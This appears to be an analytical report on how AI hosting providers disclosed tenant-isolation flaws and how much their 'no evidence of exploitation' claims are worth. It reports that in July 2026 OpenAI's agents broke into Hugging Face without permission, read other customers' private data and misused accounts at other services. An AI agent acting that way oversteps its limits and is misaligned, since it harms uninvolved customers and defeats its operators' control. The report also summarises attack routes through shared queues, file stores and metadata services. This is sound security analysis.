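Hugging Face announced Wiz's findings in a post about its new partnership with Wiz. It had recently started using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and check its cloud settings, and in the post it praised one of its "favorite Wiz features". According to CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face*, the products were meant to address some of the risks Wiz had discovered. Hugging Face planned to confirm the fixes in its regular annual penetration test, and it is not known to have published the result.

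Wiz's research on Replicate also grew out of partnerships with AI hosts, according to SoS-VO's *Critical Flaw in AI Platform Exposes Proprietary Data*, an item in a security-research news digest. Unit 42 ended its Vertex AI article by recommending a Palo Alto Networks product.

A company that sells security products benefits when a flaw looks alarming, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with a provider that is its customer or partner. It may therefore describe the attack in dramatic detail without publicly asking how long the provider was exposed. The 2024 write-ups fit that pattern, but researchers with no product to sell often leave out that question too, and Wiz did publish the registry attack that Hugging Face omitted from its own post.

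### How much detail is safe

After the July 2026 intrusion, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called on OpenAI to share far more information, "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported similar calls from others in the industry. Other companies that host or test AI systems need a description of the weaknesses to look for the same ones.

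The main objection to publishing details is that they help attackers while repairs are incomplete. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a package-storage program from JFrog. On 21 July, OpenAI said only that it was working with a vendor to patch third-party software. It named Artifactory a week later, and JFrog confirmed that it had fixed the flaw. Naming the program on 21 July would have helped attackers find the flaw at every other company that used it.

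That objection applies to publishing the cause of a flaw, and mostly before the flaw is fixed. An attacker learns almost nothing from the date a flaw appeared, the list of affected services or the dates covered by a log search. Providers could have published all three in 2024 once they had finished investigating.

Some risk remains after the repair because other hosts may have made the same mistake. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said in CTech's article that the problems at Hugging Face could affect any company offering AI as a service. But attackers can find such mistakes on their own by uploading a model and looking around, as Wiz did. In its 2026 timeline, Hugging Face described the methods and gave examples of the agents' commands, but apparently left out live credentials and internal hostnames.

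Providers sometimes have to disclose a flaw because only customers can install the fix. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) describes a flaw in a software library that Vertex AI customers run themselves. An attacker who knew a customer's project ID, which is often public, could hijack the customer's model upload and run code inside Google's service. To be protected, customers had to update the library to version 1.148.0 or later.

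### Microsoft and Cosmos DB

Microsoft's disclosure of the critical flaw that Wiz found in Cosmos DB left similar gaps, although Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI hosts. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes how a query to the researchers' own database let them run code on a gateway shared by many customers. From there they reached a signing key they could use to obtain the main key of any Cosmos DB account. Wiz published its findings on 30 July 2026, 250 days after Microsoft's first fix.

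Microsoft went further than Replicate and SAP by describing its evidence. It said it had reviewed access logs and found no unauthorised activity except the researchers' tests. It had also looked for similar attacks itself and found none. But InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* notes that Microsoft issued no CVE number or advisory, and that neither Microsoft nor Wiz said when the flaw appeared or which dates the log review covered.

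Microsoft had been more precise about an earlier flaw in the same service. In its advisory, Microsoft (2022) traced that flaw to a change made in August 2022 and dated the repair to 6 October, so customers knew the exposure had lasted ten weeks at most.

### What "no evidence" can mean

Providers use three similar-sounding reassurances. "No evidence of exploitation" is true even if nobody looked. "No customer data was compromised" is a claim about what happened, and the provider would need good records from every exposed system to know it. The most informative is a statement that logs covering the whole period of exposure show no use of the flaw, because customers can see what the provider searched and judge whether an attack would have left a trace there.

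| Case | Wording | Published by | What the search covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, April 2024 | "we have resolved all issues related to the exploit" | Hugging Face | No search mentioned |
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed without authorization" | Hugging Face, quoted by TechTarget | Not stated |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" | Hugging Face | More than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents |
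| Replicate, 2024 | "no evidence that the vulnerability was exploited" | A summary of the notice by nickstenning | Not stated |
| SAP, 2024 | "No customer data was compromised" | Wiz | Not stated |
| Google, 2024 | No statement known | – | – |
| Microsoft, 2026 | "no evidence of unauthorized activity outside of the researcher's testing activity" | Microsoft, in Wiz's write-up | Access logs, dates not stated |

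None of these is a full log search for the period of exposure. In April 2024 Hugging Face gave a general assurance that it remained diligent in detecting threats, but did not say whether attackers had used the flaws. A provider can resolve a flaw after an attacker has used it, so "resolved" does not rule out an attack, though readers may have thought it did.

The claim about Replicate also narrowed slightly as it spread, from no evidence of exploitation in the summary to no evidence in The Hacker News that anyone had exploited the flaw "to compromise customer data". Evidence that an attacker had used the queue to run free predictions would contradict the summary but not the news article. Neither text identifies who checked for exploitation.

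The sentence about SAP is the strongest of the group and the least clear. Wiz had listed files in folders sorted by customer, so it cannot have used "compromised" to mean that an outsider saw something belonging to a customer. Wiz may have meant that its own team took no customer data, which it would know. If it meant that no attacker ever had, it would have had to rely on SAP's logs, and neither company has described searching them.

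Hugging Face carried out the most extensive investigation, in July 2026. According to the summary in Schneier on Security, its staff compared the agents' own logs with records from the dataset workers and the platform's API. They used an AI model to decode most of the encrypted traffic. This is good evidence of what these agents did, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone used the same dataset flaws before 9 July. Neither the first notice nor that summary mentions a search for earlier intruders.

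Cloudflare was clearer about its search after Copy Fail. It said the search covered the 48 hours before the disclosure, so readers could see that this was only a small part of the years the flaw had existed.

### What a clean log search is worth

When a provider finds no sign of an attack, how strongly that suggests none occurred depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose attackers exploited 50 of 1,000 flaws like those of 2024, and providers could detect 60% of the attacks from their logs. Providers would find 30 attacks and miss 20, so they would find nothing for 970 flaws, 20 of which had been exploited. A search that found nothing would therefore lower the chance that a flaw had been exploited from 5% to about 2%.

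| Chance that logs would reveal an attack | Attacks missed | Providers that find nothing | Remaining chance of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 45 | 995 | 4.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 970 | 2.1% |
| 90% | 5 | 955 | 0.5% |

If a search would detect only one attack in ten, finding nothing barely lowers the probability that an attack happened. Short log retention can easily make a search this weak. If a flaw was open for 900 days and the provider keeps logs for 90, the logs cover a tenth of the period. Assuming an attack was equally likely on any day, even a perfect search of those logs would miss nine attacks out of ten.

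An attack may also look like ordinary work in the logs. At Replicate, Wiz sent its commands through a connection that the provider's own program had opened, so a log of connections to the queue would probably have shown nothing odd. SAP's file shares did not require a login, so there were no failed or unusual logins to find, and an analyst would have needed records of which pod opened which file. But a node that suddenly lists every pod in a cluster, as Wiz's did at Hugging Face, should stand out if the provider logs requests to the control plane.

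The starting figure of 5% is an assumption, and a much lower figure is justified for some flaws. To exploit the Cosmos DB flaw of 2022, an attacker needed a random 128-bit identifier that expired within an hour. At a billion guesses a second for that hour, the chance of guessing a particular identifier would be about one in 100 trillion trillion. Unless attackers had another way to learn the identifiers, Microsoft's claim that the flaw affected no customers is credible even without a log search. The flaws at SAP and Replicate had no comparable obstacle, because any customer could run code there and the rest of the attack took mainly skill and time.

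### Known break-ins

| Event | Who got in | Connection to the flaws disclosed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at Hugging Face, Replicate, SAP and Vertex AI | Researchers | Used the flaws to demonstrate them |
| Later tests with NVIDIA's container toolkit | Researchers | Used a different flaw, but reached Replicate's queue again |
| Spaces secrets, May 2024 | Unknown | None established |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Got in through new flaws, then used the kind of open metadata service that Wiz had reported |
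| Four accounts at other services, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents | None; the agents used publicly exposed credentials |

Apart from the researchers' own tests, only the July 2026 intrusion has been shown to have used a weakness disclosed in 2024, the open metadata service. The agents entered through the dataset server, a route that was not part of Wiz's published research. No intruder is known to have repeated any of the 2024 attacks in full.

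Only timing links the Spaces incident to Wiz's findings. Hugging Face said it had already fixed the flaws Wiz found, and an intruder could have got in another way. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets* (2024) describes two serious flaws in Gradio, a popular tool for building applications on Spaces. Researchers had reported them to Hugging Face in December 2023. The flaws let an attacker read files on an application's server, including its secrets, because Spaces passes secrets to applications as environment variables and Linux makes those variables available through a file. Such an attack would have exposed applications one at a time without breaking the barriers between customers.

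Careless customers had also exposed their tokens. TechTarget noted that Lasso Security, another research company, had found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens in December 2023, affecting 723 organisations. An intruder might have needed only a leaked token with access to a customer's account to change an application and make it print its secrets. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, and probably knows more about how the intruder got in than it has published. Without that information, the incident cannot count as exploitation of the flaws Wiz found.

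People may disagree about whether the 2026 intrusion was an "attack". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bruce Schneier, who writes Schneier on Security, asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Intent matters to whether OpenAI should be charged and to how much harm followed. But the barriers failed regardless of intent, because the agents entered without permission and read other customers' private data.

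The agents also used one account at each of four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI reported no sign of wider effects on those services or their other customers. These cases are weak evidence about tenant separation, because a customer who leaves a password in public can lose an account even on a platform that separates tenants perfectly.

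No other intrusion between customers of an AI host in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been publicly reported. Unit 42 saw no exploitation of the Vertex AI library flaw, and Daytona found no sign of an attack in its logs after Copy Fail. This is weak evidence that no other attacks occurred, because a provider might never notice a theft through a shared queue or file store.

The malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face in 2026 mainly threatened people who downloaded them, but if Hugging Face ran a model containing a reverse shell, the shell would also open on the platform's own machines.
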